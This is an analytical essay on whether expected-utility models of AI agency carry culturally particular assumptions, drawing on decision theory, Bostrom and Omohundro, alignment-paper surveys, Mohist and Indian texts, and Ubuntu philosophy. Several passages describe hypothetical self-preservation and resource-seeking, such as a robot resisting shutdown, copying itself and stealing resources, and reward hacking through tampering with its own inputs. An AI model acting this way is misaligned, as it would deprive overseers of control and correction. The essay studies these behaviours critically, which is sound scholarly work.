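# Whether Expected-Utility Models of Agency Embed Culturally Particular Assumptions

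## The expected-utility agent and the three claims in dispute

Many arguments that advanced artificial intelligence could be dangerous start from a picture of an agent that ranks possible outcomes, estimates how likely each action is to produce each outcome, and takes the action with the best result on average. Writers on AI safety use this picture to predict that machines with very different goals will all try to stay switched on and gather resources. Critics object that the picture is a Western idea of the person, not a neutral account of intelligence. They draw on Ubuntu (a southern African tradition that holds that a person becomes a person through other people), Indigenous thought, and other traditions that put relationships before individuals. If they are right, the prediction might hold only for agents that fit the Western idea.

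### The axioms and the theorem

Expected utility is the average of the numerical values of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An expected-utility agent is one whose choices an observer can describe as always taking the action with the highest expected utility. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out which preferences fit this description. They considered preferences over lotteries, meaning any options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities, and set four conditions, or axioms, on these preferences.

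Completeness means that, of any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Indifference counts as a judgement, such as liking apples and bananas equally well. Completeness rules out having no view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example where having no view seems natural, which is whether it is better that two more people in the world learn to read or that two more people reach the age of sixty.

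Transitivity means that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

Continuity requires that, for any three options ranked best, middle and worst, there is some probability at which a gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as getting the middle one for sure. So however terrible an outcome is, the agent would accept some small enough chance of it in exchange for a modest gain. Many people say they would accept no risk of death for ten dollars, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the same people would probably cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill.

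Independence is the hardest of the four to see at a glance. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of someone who prefers an apple to a banana and must choose between two coins with the same weighting. Both coins give chocolate on tails, but on heads one gives an apple and the other a banana. Independence requires this person to prefer flipping the apple coin, whatever the weighting, because the chocolate is common to both and should make no difference.

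The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if one can assign a number, a utility, to each outcome so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Mathematicians call such a result a representation theorem. Li (2025) verified it in *From Axioms to Algorithms* using Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The proof is sound, but philosophers and economists still dispute whether a reasonable agent has to obey the axioms.

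An example shows how utilities are assigned. An agent prefers outcome A to B and B to C. We can give A a utility of 1 and C a utility of 0, since these two values are a free choice, like the fixed points of a thermometer. We then offer the agent either B for certain or a gamble that yields A with some probability and otherwise C, and vary the probability until the agent is indifferent. If that happens at 70%, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, so B must also have a utility of 0.7. A fair coin flip between A and C has an expected utility of 0.5, so the agent must prefer B to the coin flip, even though it was never offered that choice.

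This reasoning uses every axiom. Completeness ensures that the agent can compare every pair of options, and continuity ensures that a break-even probability exists. The 70% gamble and the coin flip differ only in one fifth of the total probability, which goes to A in the gamble and to C in the flip. By independence, the agent therefore prefers the gamble to the flip, and by transitivity it also prefers the gamble to B.

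If the scale had run from −10 to 10, B would have had a value of 4 and the coin flip a value of 0, but every choice would have been the same. The numbers represent only how one agent's preferences relate to one another. The agent need not have these numbers in mind, since an observer who knows the preferences can assign them afterwards.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, as in a casino, but an agent usually has to estimate them itself. The statistician Leonard Savage covered that case in 1954 with a richer set of axioms, from which one can derive both the agent's utilities and the probabilities that represent its beliefs. Arguments about AI mostly rely on this broader version, since a machine acting in the world isn't given the probabilities.

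### What the axioms leave open

People debating AI often conflate expected-utility theory with utilitarianism, self-interest, reward maximization and goal-directedness, none of which follows from its axioms.

Utilitarianism is the moral doctrine that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare, summed over everyone. Adding up different people's welfare requires a common unit, which the theorem does not provide. Two people may rank three holiday destinations in the same order and accept the same gambles between them, while one would love the best destination and the other considers it only the least bad. Their utility functions can be identical, so the functions can't show whose holiday matters more.

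Self-interest is the trait of *homo economicus*, the economic man of textbooks, but the expected-utility axioms do not require it. They restrict the pattern of an agent's preferences and do not specify what the agent must value. A mother who ranks every outcome by how her children fare can satisfy all four axioms. Still, the two ideas are easy to confuse. Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, applies the name *homo economicus* to decision-makers who strictly follow expected-utility theory, and notes that the basic model implicitly assumes that the results of a decision fall only on the person who makes it. The theorem does not depend on this assumption.

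Reward maximization comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program receives a number, the reward, after each step and learns to make the total as large as possible over time. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the "reward hypothesis", that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing such a total. Bowling and colleagues investigated what this hypothesis assumes. They let preferences range over histories, meaning whole sequences of observations and actions. The four axioms then yield a reward, but it is only the change in utility that each step brings, and calculating it may take a complete memory of everything that came before. The usual kind of reward depends on the latest step alone, and to get it they needed a fifth axiom. Roughly, if the same step is added to the start of two histories, the agent's preference between them may keep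 its strength or shrink by a factor that depends only on that step, but the added step may not create a preference where there was none.

Preferences that depend on promises violate this fifth axiom. An agent might be indifferent between taking a parcel to a neighbour and doing nothing, but prefer to deliver the parcel if it has promised to. Such an agent can satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, yet no reward of the usual kind can represent its preferences unless every later observation includes a record of the promise. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) also needs conditions beyond the original four axioms to derive rewards that simply add up. The objection that reward-driven machines cannot represent obligations that depend on past events may therefore be a good one against standard reinforcement learning but not apply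 to expected-utility theory.

Goal-directedness is the loosest of the four ideas. A goal-directed system selects its actions for where they lead, and Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, treats this as a matter of degree. A thermostat pursues a temperature, while a chess engine pursues checkmate by planning many moves ahead. An expected-utility agent need not be goal-directed, because the theorem puts no limit on what counts as an outcome. If outcomes are whole histories, any system maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to every history in which it acts exactly as it does and 0 to all the rest. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) makes this point about histories, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) gives the limiting case of an "agent" that does nothing. Fitting the theorem is therefore no reason to expect a system to plan unless one also knows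 something about which outcomes it values.

An agent can also pursue a goal without satisfying the expected-utility axioms. A chess player who has no view on whether literacy or long life matters more violates completeness but still plays to win.

### Intelligence as success at reaching goals

The axioms concern preferences, so drawing conclusions about intelligent machines from them also requires an account of intelligence. The most influential formal account comes from two AI researchers, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who wanted a definition that would cover people, dogs, robots and programs. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they looked for common features in psychologists' definitions and arrived at their own: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

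In their mathematical version, an agent and an environment take turns sending signals. The agent sends actions, and the environment sends back observations, each with a reward between 0 and 1 that indicates how well the agent is doing. The agent's success in an environment is the total reward it can expect there, which is never more than 1. Its intelligence combines its success across the infinitely many environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate, with simpler environments counting for more. This weighting rests on Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects this use of Occam's razor.

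Expected utility enters this definition through the averaged score that an outside examiner gives the agent. Legg and Hutter allow the agent to be anything that turns a history into a next action, including a person pushing buttons on a keyboard. They do not require it to have complete or transitive preferences.

A relational critic can still object to Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence. They observe that practically every proposed definition treats intelligence as a property of an individual who interacts with an external environment, and they build their formalism on that division. One definition they discuss, by the psychologist Anne Anastasi, ties intelligence to the abilities a person needs for survival and advancement "within a particular culture". They consider it compatible with their own because culture is naturally part of the agent's environment. For anyone who thinks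 that relationships make individuals what they are, this settles the main question in passing by placing culture outside the agent. Legg and Hutter also acknowledge that cultures emphasise different abilities, which makes truly objective comparison of human test scores difficult and perhaps impossible. Scoring an agent across a vast range of environments partly addresses the worry about which tasks to count, but it keeps the same boundary between the agent and its environment.

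### The prediction of convergence

The idea that very different machines would have the same drives comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper from the proceedings of a 2008 conference, Omohundro (2007) defined these drives as tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". On his account, goal-seeking systems will model and improve themselves, clarify their goals, express them as utility functions, and behave more and more like the rational agents of economics. He also expected them to protect their utility functions from modification and the systems that measure utility from corruption, to protect themselves from harm, and to acquire resources and use them efficiently.

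*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), the transcript of a short presentation from March 2008, illustrates the drives with a chess robot that resists being unplugged, copies itself onto other machines and steals resources. One of the talk's two arguments relies on expected utility. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste its energy, and others can exploit it. A self-improving machine would look for such flaws in itself and remove them, and in the limit it would behave as an expected-utility agent. Omohundro presents this as the content of the "expected utility theorem", but the theorem only connects the axioms with a numerical description of preferences. The claim that agents who violate the axioms suffer losses is a separate, contested coherence argument.

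The other, much shorter argument is that a robot can't play chess once someone has switched it off. This argument doesn't depend on a theorem, and it would apply equally well to a robot with muddled preferences about everything except chess.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He distinguishes final goals, which an agent wants for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it wants as a means to something else. His instrumental convergence thesis is that attaining any of several instrumental values would make an agent's goal more likely to be realized "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so these values are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". His examples are preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals unchanged, improving one's own thinking, developing better technology, and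 acquiring resources. Bostrom credits Omohundro with the underlying idea but finds the word "drive" misleading, noting that people file tax returns to avoid trouble but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The companion orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of this skill could be combined with more or less any final goal, so a highly intelligent machine's only final goal might be to count grains of sand. In many situations, a machine whose goal lies in the future can do more to achieve it by continuing to exist, which gives the machine a reason to survive even if it does not value survival for its own sake. Bostrom's account does not require a separate self either. Software agents that can copy themselves and swap memories might form what he calls a "functional soup", in which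 goals persist and individual bodies or personalities hardly matter.

The thesis moves from the claim that certain means would help with a wide range of goals to the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents will pursue those means. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates these claims. Money would help most people with most of what they want, but few would rob a bank for it, even if they could get away with it, because they also value fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Thorstad adds that many arguments for moving from the first claim to the second assume that artificial agents have goals and optimize them, often in something like the expected-utility sense, and that this assumption may not be obvious.

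### Origin, content and dependence

The charge of cultural bias contains three claims. The origin claim is that the expected-utility model came out of European thought. The content claim is that other traditions do not share its assumptions. The dependence claim is that agents can be predicted to converge on seeking survival and resources only under those assumptions.

The origin claim could be true even if the content claim is false. Naudé traces expected utility back to the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli in 1738, but where an idea began does not show how widely it applies. The numeral zero came from India, and arithmetic that uses it holds everywhere. Similarly, people well beyond Europe who have never heard of Bernoulli may rank outcomes consistently and weigh them by their likelihood, in which case the model would describe them too.

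The content claim also depends on which assumptions one has in mind. The complaint that the model portrays people as selfish applies to economic man. The axioms do not even require the preferences to belong to a single person, since a family council could satisfy them. A more relevant objection to the axioms would be that some goods cannot be compared, which contradicts completeness, or that no gain could justify even the smallest risk to something sacred, which contradicts continuity. The objection that persons are not separate from their relationships bears more directly on Legg and Hutter's boundary between agent and environment than on von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

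The dependence claim could be false even if the content claim is true. An agent might refuse to rank ancestral land against health, and so violate completeness, but still have the settled aim of keeping a quarrel between two families from turning violent. It cannot mediate if it is switched off. Bostrom's argument about survival applies to it, because that argument requires only a goal that extends into the future and some skill at choosing means. Thorstad isolates the further step of concluding that the agent would resist being switched off. That step could fail, because the agent's other commitments might forbid resistance.

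Other parts of the prediction look more dependent on the model. Bostrom considers an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, an expected-utility maximizer could keep checking its count and gathering resources for more checks, as long as each check slightly raised the probability of success and no other action had a higher expected utility. An agent that needed only a high enough probability of success would stop once it reached that level. The dependence claim may therefore be false for survival but true for unlimited acquisition of resources.

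Even if all three claims were true, the prediction could still hold for machines, because engineers may build AI systems to fit the model. Naudé suggests that AI systems may resemble *homo economicus* more closely than human beings do. The model could therefore describe such systems accurately even if it misdescribes most of the world's people.

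## What the historical record and the alignment literature show

The origin claim is the easiest of the three to check, because the people who built the expected-utility model published each step. Their publications also show when they added each assumption, which matters because critics often criticize the whole model for an assumption that only one step introduced.

### From gambling to rational machines

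In 1654 the French mathematicians Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat exchanged letters about how two gamblers should divide the stakes if they have to end a game early. Their solution gives each player the average of what he could still win, weighted by the chances. Pascal later argued for belief in God by similarly weighing a chance of infinite happiness against a finite loss. These arguments brought probability into decisions about how to act.

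Valuing gambles by their average payout soon led to an absurd result. Suppose a casino tosses a coin until it lands heads, and pays one ducat if that happens on the first toss, two on the second, four on the third and so on. The average payout is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 4 + ... Every possible toss adds half a ducat, so the sum has no limit, yet few people would pay even twenty ducats to play. Nicholas Bernoulli posed this puzzle, the St. Petersburg paradox. As Bowling and colleagues recount, his cousin Daniel Bernoulli and Gabriel Cramer independently answered it by averaging what the money is worth to the gambler. In Daniel Bernoulli's version of 1738, an extra ducat matters less the richer one already is, and every doubling of wealth is an equal improvement. A gambler with no other money should then value the game at exactly two ducats. This gave the formula for expected utility, which was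 advice to one gambler about his own money and contained no moral doctrine.

The English philosophers Jeremy Bentham, in a book printed in 1780, and John Stuart Mill, in 1861, asked a different question, which was how to tell right acts and laws from wrong ones. They judged by the happiness of everyone affected, and used "utility" to mean what produces happiness. Expected-utility theory took its vocabulary from Bentham, but not its formula. Economists adopted his word, and a translator later used it for *emolumentum*, or advantage, in Bernoulli's Latin text.

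Bowling and colleagues credit the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey with the first formal axiomatic treatment of utility, in 1926. For Bentham, utility was an amount of pleasure that caused people's choices, but in von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 theorem it only summarises a pattern of preferences, whatever their cause. Savage added the agent's own probabilities in 1954, and *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) describes his theory as the de facto theory of rationality in AI and reinforcement learning.

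The next step was a way to calculate good choices over time. Much of that work took place at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that grew out of a US Air Force project and employed many of the Cold War's nuclear strategists. There, in the 1950s, the mathematician Richard Bellman developed dynamic programming, which finds the best sequence of actions by working backwards from the end. Reinforcement learning still relies on his equations. O'Sullivan's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* goes further and calls RAND the nursery for an idea of intelligence "as pure calculation, divorced from culture or politics".

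That is a polemical description, and it leaves out RAND's dissenters. Herbert Simon's model of a chooser who stops at the first option that is good enough, now called a satisficer, circulated as a RAND paper in 1953. Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst, published a challenge to Savage's axioms in 1961. In his example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but also on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference implies that red is likelier than black and the second that black is likelier than red, so no set of probabilities fits both.

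Artificial intelligence defined rational agents in terms of logic before it adopted expected utility. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, a 1995 paper by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian, describes a logical definition from John McCarthy (1958) and Allen Newell (1981), under which an agent should take any action that it believes is guaranteed to achieve one of its goals. This definition needs no probabilities and no ranking of outcomes. In the same year, Russell and Peter Norvig published *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which became the field's standard textbook. They organised it around the rational agent, which takes the action it expects to score best on some measure of performance.

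Writers on AI risk adopted this model of an agent. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to come to fit it. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Bill Hibbard uses it to study future systems and considers what would happen to an agent that violated von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Without completeness, the agent may be unable to choose between two actions. Violating continuity does not stop it from choosing, nor does violating independence if outcomes are whole histories. O'Sullivan dates the spread of these ideas among futurists around Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute to the 1980s and 1990s. That is too early for most of the spread, since Yudkowsky and others founded the institute in 2000 and Bostrom named instrumental convergence in 2012.

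Everyone in this lineage worked in Europe or North America. For the formal model, then, the origin claim is correct.

### What 94 alignment papers assume

The model's lineage does not show how far researchers still rely on it. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) looked for the theory of human values implicit in research on "value alignment", the attempt to make AI systems act on human values. They began with four highly cited papers and collected the papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them (snowball sampling). This gave 576 papers, which they sorted by number of citations. They discarded papers that mentioned value alignment only in passing and kept 94. Five of the co-authors annotated these, two to a paper, by answering thirteen questions about each. They discussed many of their disagreements but did not settle all of them.

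A review of 94 papers found that 87% use utility maximization, openly or implicitly. It also found that 82% treat preferences as a stand-in for values, while 9% start from principles. Although 90% treat values as measurable, 79% neither define nor describe what they mean by values, and 91% do not name a particular group of people whose values a system should follow. Only 29 papers report how many people rated the model's answers, and the number is usually below 100.

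Each figure's reliability depends on how often two readers of the same paper gave the same answer. Smart and colleagues report the raw rate of agreement and Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when readers agree as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

| Question | Finding | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences or principles? | 82% preferences | 85.5% | 0.467 |
| Uses utility maximization? | 87% yes | 84.2% | 0.365 |
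| States whose values? | 91% name no group | 80.1% | 0.302 |
| Thin or thick account of values? | 66% thin | 52.8% | 0.239 |
| Defines values? | 79% no | 75.1% | 0.221 |
| Values static or dynamic? | 53% static | 51.0% | 0.133 |
| Values individual or collective? | "most" individual | 60.8% | 0.028 |

A "thin" account treats values only as a matter of calculation, while a "thick" one describes them in their social setting. Smart and colleagues put overall agreement at around 85%, but the fifteen rows of their table average about 70%. Kappa can be misleadingly low when nearly every paper gets the same answer, which may explain some of the modest values near the top of the table. It does not explain the low kappa for the question about individual and collective values, because raw agreement there is also poor.

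The survey gives fair evidence that these papers describe maximizing something and treat preferences as values, but almost no evidence that they are individualist. Two careful readers with the same instructions often disagreed about whether a paper treated values as individual or collective. That question also covers where values come from or how researchers measure them, for example in one-on-one conversations or across communities. A researcher can interview people one at a time without believing that people are separate from their relationships.

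Smart and colleagues also argue that adopting preference optimization commits a researcher, at a minimum, to believing that values are individual, static, abstract and "monist", meaning that there is ultimately only one kind of value. This doesn't follow, because a utility function can rank outcomes by how a whole village fares, and a single scale can combine many different goods, much as a price can reflect both the taste of a meal and the view from the table. The usual training method arguably has the opposite fault, since it pools comparisons from many raters into one score as if a single person had made them all, and the differences between individuals are lost.

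The choice of starting papers also favours a high figure, because all four belong to the line of work that led to reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare pairs of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which they would prefer, and training pushes the first model towards answers with high predicted scores. Papers that cite this work will mostly describe systems trained to maximize a score, and Smart and colleagues themselves say that the 87% is not surprising. The figure mainly measures reward maximization in the training of language models, not how many people who predict power-seeking machines rely on von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

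Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, come closer to that question. They searched two scholarly databases for peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk, found 233 and kept 81. They report no shared technical model of the agent. Many of the papers define AI by comparison with human abilities, and a considerable proportion tie the loss of control to consciousness, self-awareness or moral feeling, none of which is part of the expected-utility model. The restriction to peer-reviewed work excluded most of the books and online essays in which the argument about instrumental convergence developed. They note that critics object to a "Western mechanistic and reductionist framing of intelligence", but did not set out to test that objection.

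### Whether reinforcement learning is utilitarian

Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, argues that a particular moral theory, hedonistic act utilitarianism, is built into the mathematics of reinforcement learning. A reinforcement learner receives a reward signal and chooses actions using a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow in the long run. On Roff's account, a hedonistic act utilitarian follows the same logic, judging each act by its expected consequences and using pleasure and pain as the signal for what is good. Roff also supports the argument with history. The idea of utility passed from Bentham to von Neumann and Morgenstern, then to Bellman, and from there into machine learning, and Roff holds that its content stayed the same throughout.

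The distinction between utilitarianism and reward maximization counts against the conclusion. A reinforcement learner maximizes whatever number its designer supplies, such as 1 for winning at chess, and is utilitarian only if that number is the sum of everyone's welfare. In one of Roff's own examples, someone jumps a queue because their time is worth more to them and ignores the other person's place. That is self-interest, since an act utilitarian would have to count the delay to the people behind. The historical argument also has a gap, because Bernoulli's formula is older than Bentham's book and the 1944 theorem dropped the reference to pleasure.

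Roff's comparison is stronger when applied to maximizing itself. Bentham held that the children's game of push-pin is as good as poetry if it gives as much pleasure. The philosopher Robert Nozick later imagined a machine that supplies any experience one likes, and thought it counted against hedonism that a hedonist should plug in for life. Engineers face the same problem in reward hacking, where a program collects its reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. Roff cites work by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, who found that reinforcement learners would tamper with their own inputs if they could. Such tampering would still serve the learner's objective of maximizing reward. This argument applies to any maximizer with a flawed signal, whether or not it is utilitarian, selfish or Western.

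Roff also identifies an assumption closer to the relational critics' concern. Reinforcement learning treats the agent and its environment as separate things. A chess player, for example, can move pieces within the rules but can't change the size of the board. Constructivists in international relations theory hold, by contrast, that agents and social structures make each other what they are. On that view, a learner's actions could change the environment's basic structure, and the environment could change the learner in turn. Legg and Hutter drew the same boundary between agent and environment in their definition of intelligence, and this objection to it comes from within Western social science.

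As a remedy, Roff suggests borrowing the idea of moderation from virtue ethics and giving a machine a way to register that it has had enough reward, but admits that the mathematics would be hard.

### Weighing outcomes in ancient China and India

The historical record supports calling expected-utility models "Western" in the sense that the formal model has a Western history. Critics often make the stronger claim that choosing actions by their results is itself a Western habit, but ancient texts from elsewhere count against that.

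The Mohists, followers of the Chinese thinker Mozi, wrote between the fifth and third centuries BCE, some two thousand years before Bentham. They judged practices by whether they benefit the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Mohism lists these benefits as material wealth, a large population and social order. The Mohists asked, for instance, whether lavish funerals and long mourning enrich the poor, increase the population, and bring safety and order. If not, they argued, a benevolent person should work to abolish them. They opposed wars of aggression partly by listing the harms in detail, including rotting tents, lean horses and unharvested crops.

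Mohist ethics is consequentialist (it judges what is right by results), but according to the *Encyclopedia*, individualism is almost completely absent from Mohist thought. The Mohists saw people as largely constituted by their roles, such as father and son or ruler and subject, and counted the virtues of those roles among the goods to promote. They usually judged whole ways of life rather than single acts. A tradition can therefore choose by consequences and still hold that relationships make people who they are.

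The later Mohists also described how to weigh one outcome against another. Kim (2025), in *Human Value in the Later Mohist Texts*, discusses a passage on someone who loses a finger to save a wrist, which counts as choosing both the greater benefit and the lesser harm. The Mohists add that where the benefit to the world is the same, even between living and dying, "there is no choosing". On Kim's reading, there is then no basis for preferring either option, which is close to what decision theorists mean by indifference. Kim argues that the later Mohists valued people for their own sake, but that benefit to the world decides who receives this concern. They withdrew it from known robbers, and sometimes from innocent people whose sacrifice would bring a greater benefit.

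It is less certain whether any of this amounts to maximizing. In *Mohism and Maximizing*, an online discussion among scholars, one participant points out that Mozi never says one must produce the best overall state of affairs. Mozi might have meant only that one should choose what benefits people over what harms them, which leaves open the choice between two beneficial options. Another replies that anyone who always takes the more beneficial of two options is already maximizing. *Is Mohism Really Li-Promotionalism?* questions the standard reading on other grounds, disputing whether a short line that equates righteousness with benefit (*li*) makes benefit both necessary and sufficient for what is right.

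Translation may also make the Mohists sound more like Bentham than they were. Nie and Wu (2021) trace the successive Chinese terms for "utilitarianism" and find that modern scholars' understanding of the word developed together with their understanding of Mohism. The Mohists compared outcomes but had no calculus of probabilities, so they are evidence of consequentialist reasoning outside Europe, not of expected-utility reasoning.

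The *Arthashastra*, a Sanskrit manual for rulers, is a more hard-headed case from Indian statecraft. Kautilya, its traditional author, tells a would-be conqueror to compare his strength with the enemy's and to consider the place, the season, the likely loss of men and money, the profits and the danger. If the comparison is favourable, he should march with his full force, and "otherwise, he should keep quiet". Liebig (2014), in *Kauṭilya's Arthaśāstra*, dates the work to around 300 BCE, though other scholars put its compilation several centuries later. Kamal (2018) finds in it a consistent ranking of grand strategies. This finding is suggestive, but it partly reflects the framework Kamal borrowed, which is used to identify ranked preferences.

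Influence also ran from India to the West. Liebig notes that Hans Morgenthau, a founder of the realist school of international relations in the United States, said his theory drew partly on ancient Indian philosophy. Some of the strategic thinking that critics call "Western" may therefore have Indian roots.

Of the two traditions, the *Arthashastra* is more relevant to instrumental convergence. Kautilya's king treats strength and resources as means to his ends, as Bostrom's argument requires, and does so without a utility function. But the book is advice for human rulers, who already want power for many reasons, so it can't show that every capable agent would reason this way.

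### European opponents of maximizing

The label is also inaccurate because some of the best-known objections to maximizing come from Europe. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* lists Aristotle's ethics among the sources of the ideal of perfect rationality, and Aristotle did write that people deliberate about means and not about ends. But in his account, virtue aims at the right amount, so a generous person gives to the right people at the right time, and giving more is not always better. He also held that human beings are political by nature, and that anyone who could live without a community would be a beast or a god.

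Immanuel Kant held that one must never treat people merely as means, however much good would come of it. Philosophers call such a limit a side constraint because it restricts how an agent may pursue its goals and is not itself another goal to weigh. Kim's comparison reverses the usual stereotype, since the later Mohists allow the sacrifice of an innocent person for the benefit of the world, while Kant, the European philosopher, forbids it.

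Feminist philosophers have criticised the idea of the self-sufficient chooser. *Relational Autonomy* (2000), edited by Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar, collects accounts in which people develop and exercise the ability to run their own lives through relationships and social conditions. These philosophers mostly want to keep the concept of autonomy and explain it better, and they object to the picture of the isolated person more than to the arithmetic of expected utility.

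It would be more accurate to say that the model belongs to one line of work in mathematics, economics and engineering than to call it "Western". That line of work had opponents in Europe and America at every stage, and the habit of choosing by results is not confined to the West.

### What an origin can explain

The history of the expected-utility model does not settle whether the model is true. Judging a claim true or false by its origin is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. The prediction that machines will resist being switched off, for example, is not false just because the people who made it learned decision theory from a textbook with roots in the Cold War. Smart and colleagues come close to this fallacy when they infer that alignment methods are inadequate from the methods' origins in economics. But they also cite empirical criticisms of rational choice theory, including work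 by anthropologists, and those would count against the model whoever had invented it.

A model's origin can still explain why researchers did not examine alternatives. McCarthy's goal-based agent and Simon's satisficer were both available before 1960. Maximizers had the better mathematics. Engineers could use Bellman's methods to compute a good policy, and Roff concedes that an agent with a sense of "enough" would be harder to formalise. Once textbooks, software and training methods all assume a maximizer, a researcher can work for years without having to defend the assumption. Most of the sampled papers never define values, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

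If researchers adopted the expected-utility model because it was easy to compute with, its use by nearly all of them is poor evidence that every intelligent agent must fit it.

Smart and colleagues also suggest, like Naudé, that AI systems may fit the model better than people do. They ask whether anyone should be surprised that language models behave according to utility theory when developers train them on its axioms. This overstates the role of the axioms, since developers reward particular answers rather than teach the theory, but years of such training could still produce systems that pursue a score consistently.

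## The argument from Ubuntu and African accounts of the person

Testing the content claim requires looking at other traditions. African philosophers were debating what makes someone a person decades before anyone applied their answers to AI. Writers on AI usually call this debate ubuntu, a word from the Nguni languages of southern Africa often translated as "humanness". Its best-known saying, *umuntu ngumuntu ngabantu*, means that a person is a person through other persons. But the debate extends well beyond southern Africa, and its main participants disagree.

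### Four accounts of the person

The Kenyan theologian John Mbiti gave the usual English formula in 1969: "I am, because we are; and since we are, therefore I am." Jecker, Atuire and Ajei (2022), in *The Moral Standing of Social Robots*, also quote his claim that individuals owe their existence to other people, including past generations. The formula is controversial when it means that the community comes first and makes the individual a person, rather than only that children need others to raise them.

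The Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti defended that stronger claim in 1984. He held that Western accounts define a person by a fixed quality, such as rationality, will or memory, while in African thought the community defines the person. On his account, a newborn is human but becomes a person only gradually, by taking on the obligations of a place in the community. An older individual is therefore usually more of a person than a younger one, and some people fail to become persons at all. His evidence included the fact that speakers of English and other languages call a baby "it". He also pointed out that African communities hold elaborate funerals for the old but mourn small children with little ritual.

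Mogobe Ramose, a South African philosopher, treats ubuntu as an account of what exists, from which its ethics follows. He divides the word into *ubu-*, which refers to be-ing in general, before it takes any particular form, and *-ntu*, the point at which it becomes some particular thing. He hyphenates "be-ing" to present it as an unending activity. On this view, an individual is one of the forms that a single continuous process keeps taking. Ramose thus questions whether human beings were ever fully separate, which goes further than Menkiti's question of how separate human beings acquire a status.

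The Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye rejects much of Menkiti's account. In *Person and community in African thought* (2002), he points out that the Akan language of Ghana uses the same pronoun for babies, elders and dogs, and that the Ga-Dangme languages use one pronoun for everything, including stones. By Menkiti's reasoning, elders would not be persons either. Gyekye also denies that funerals measure personhood. He argues that their scale depends on what the dead person achieved, and that Akan families hold back their grief for a child partly because they believe too much of it would make the mother infertile.

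Some Akan expressions seem to favour Menkiti. Speakers say that a cruel or selfish man "is not a person". Gyekye takes this as a judgement on the man's conduct, which makes sense only if the speakers already think him capable of better. He argues that people can fail to gain social status but not to be persons. He also notes that Menkiti ties personhood to ethical maturity, which looks much like the kind of fixed quality that Menkiti called Western.

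Gyekye calls his position moderate communitarianism. He accepts that nobody is self-sufficient, citing an Akan maxim that a person is not a palm tree. He also accepts that the community comes before the individual, because it supplies the values and goals among which people choose. But he argues that human beings also have reason, a capacity for virtue and a will of their own, which the community nurtures but does not create. Relationships therefore only partly constitute a person. If they did so completely, he argues, nobody could step back from a communal practice and reject it, yet people do this, and communal values change as a result. He holds that individual rights follow from the dignity of beings with these capacities.

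Philosophers still disagree about this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Akan Philosophy of the Person* describes a similar debate between Gyekye and his fellow Ghanaian Kwasi Wiredu, who held that personhood among the Akan does come by degrees. *The Menkiti-Gyekye conversation* criticises Menkiti for forcing an African view into the terms of modern philosophy, and asks whether Gyekye avoids those terms.

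African accounts of the person therefore differ, and they conflict with the expected-utility model in different places. Gyekye's communal individual sets some goals and pursues them, which is all that Bostrom's argument about survival requires. Menkiti's account concerns who counts as a person, which the axioms do not address. Ramose's reading is the most fundamental challenge, because it disputes the boundary between agent and environment on which Legg and Hutter built their definition of intelligence.

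### From the rational person to the relational one

Sabelo Mhlambi applied these ideas to AI in *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020). He argues that the development of AI has depended on a traditional Western view that rationality makes someone a person, and that this view has always excluded some people. He connects it with colonialism, racism and sexism, which in turn shaped the data and purposes of AI systems. He concludes that a relational view of the person should replace the rational one as the basis for governing AI.

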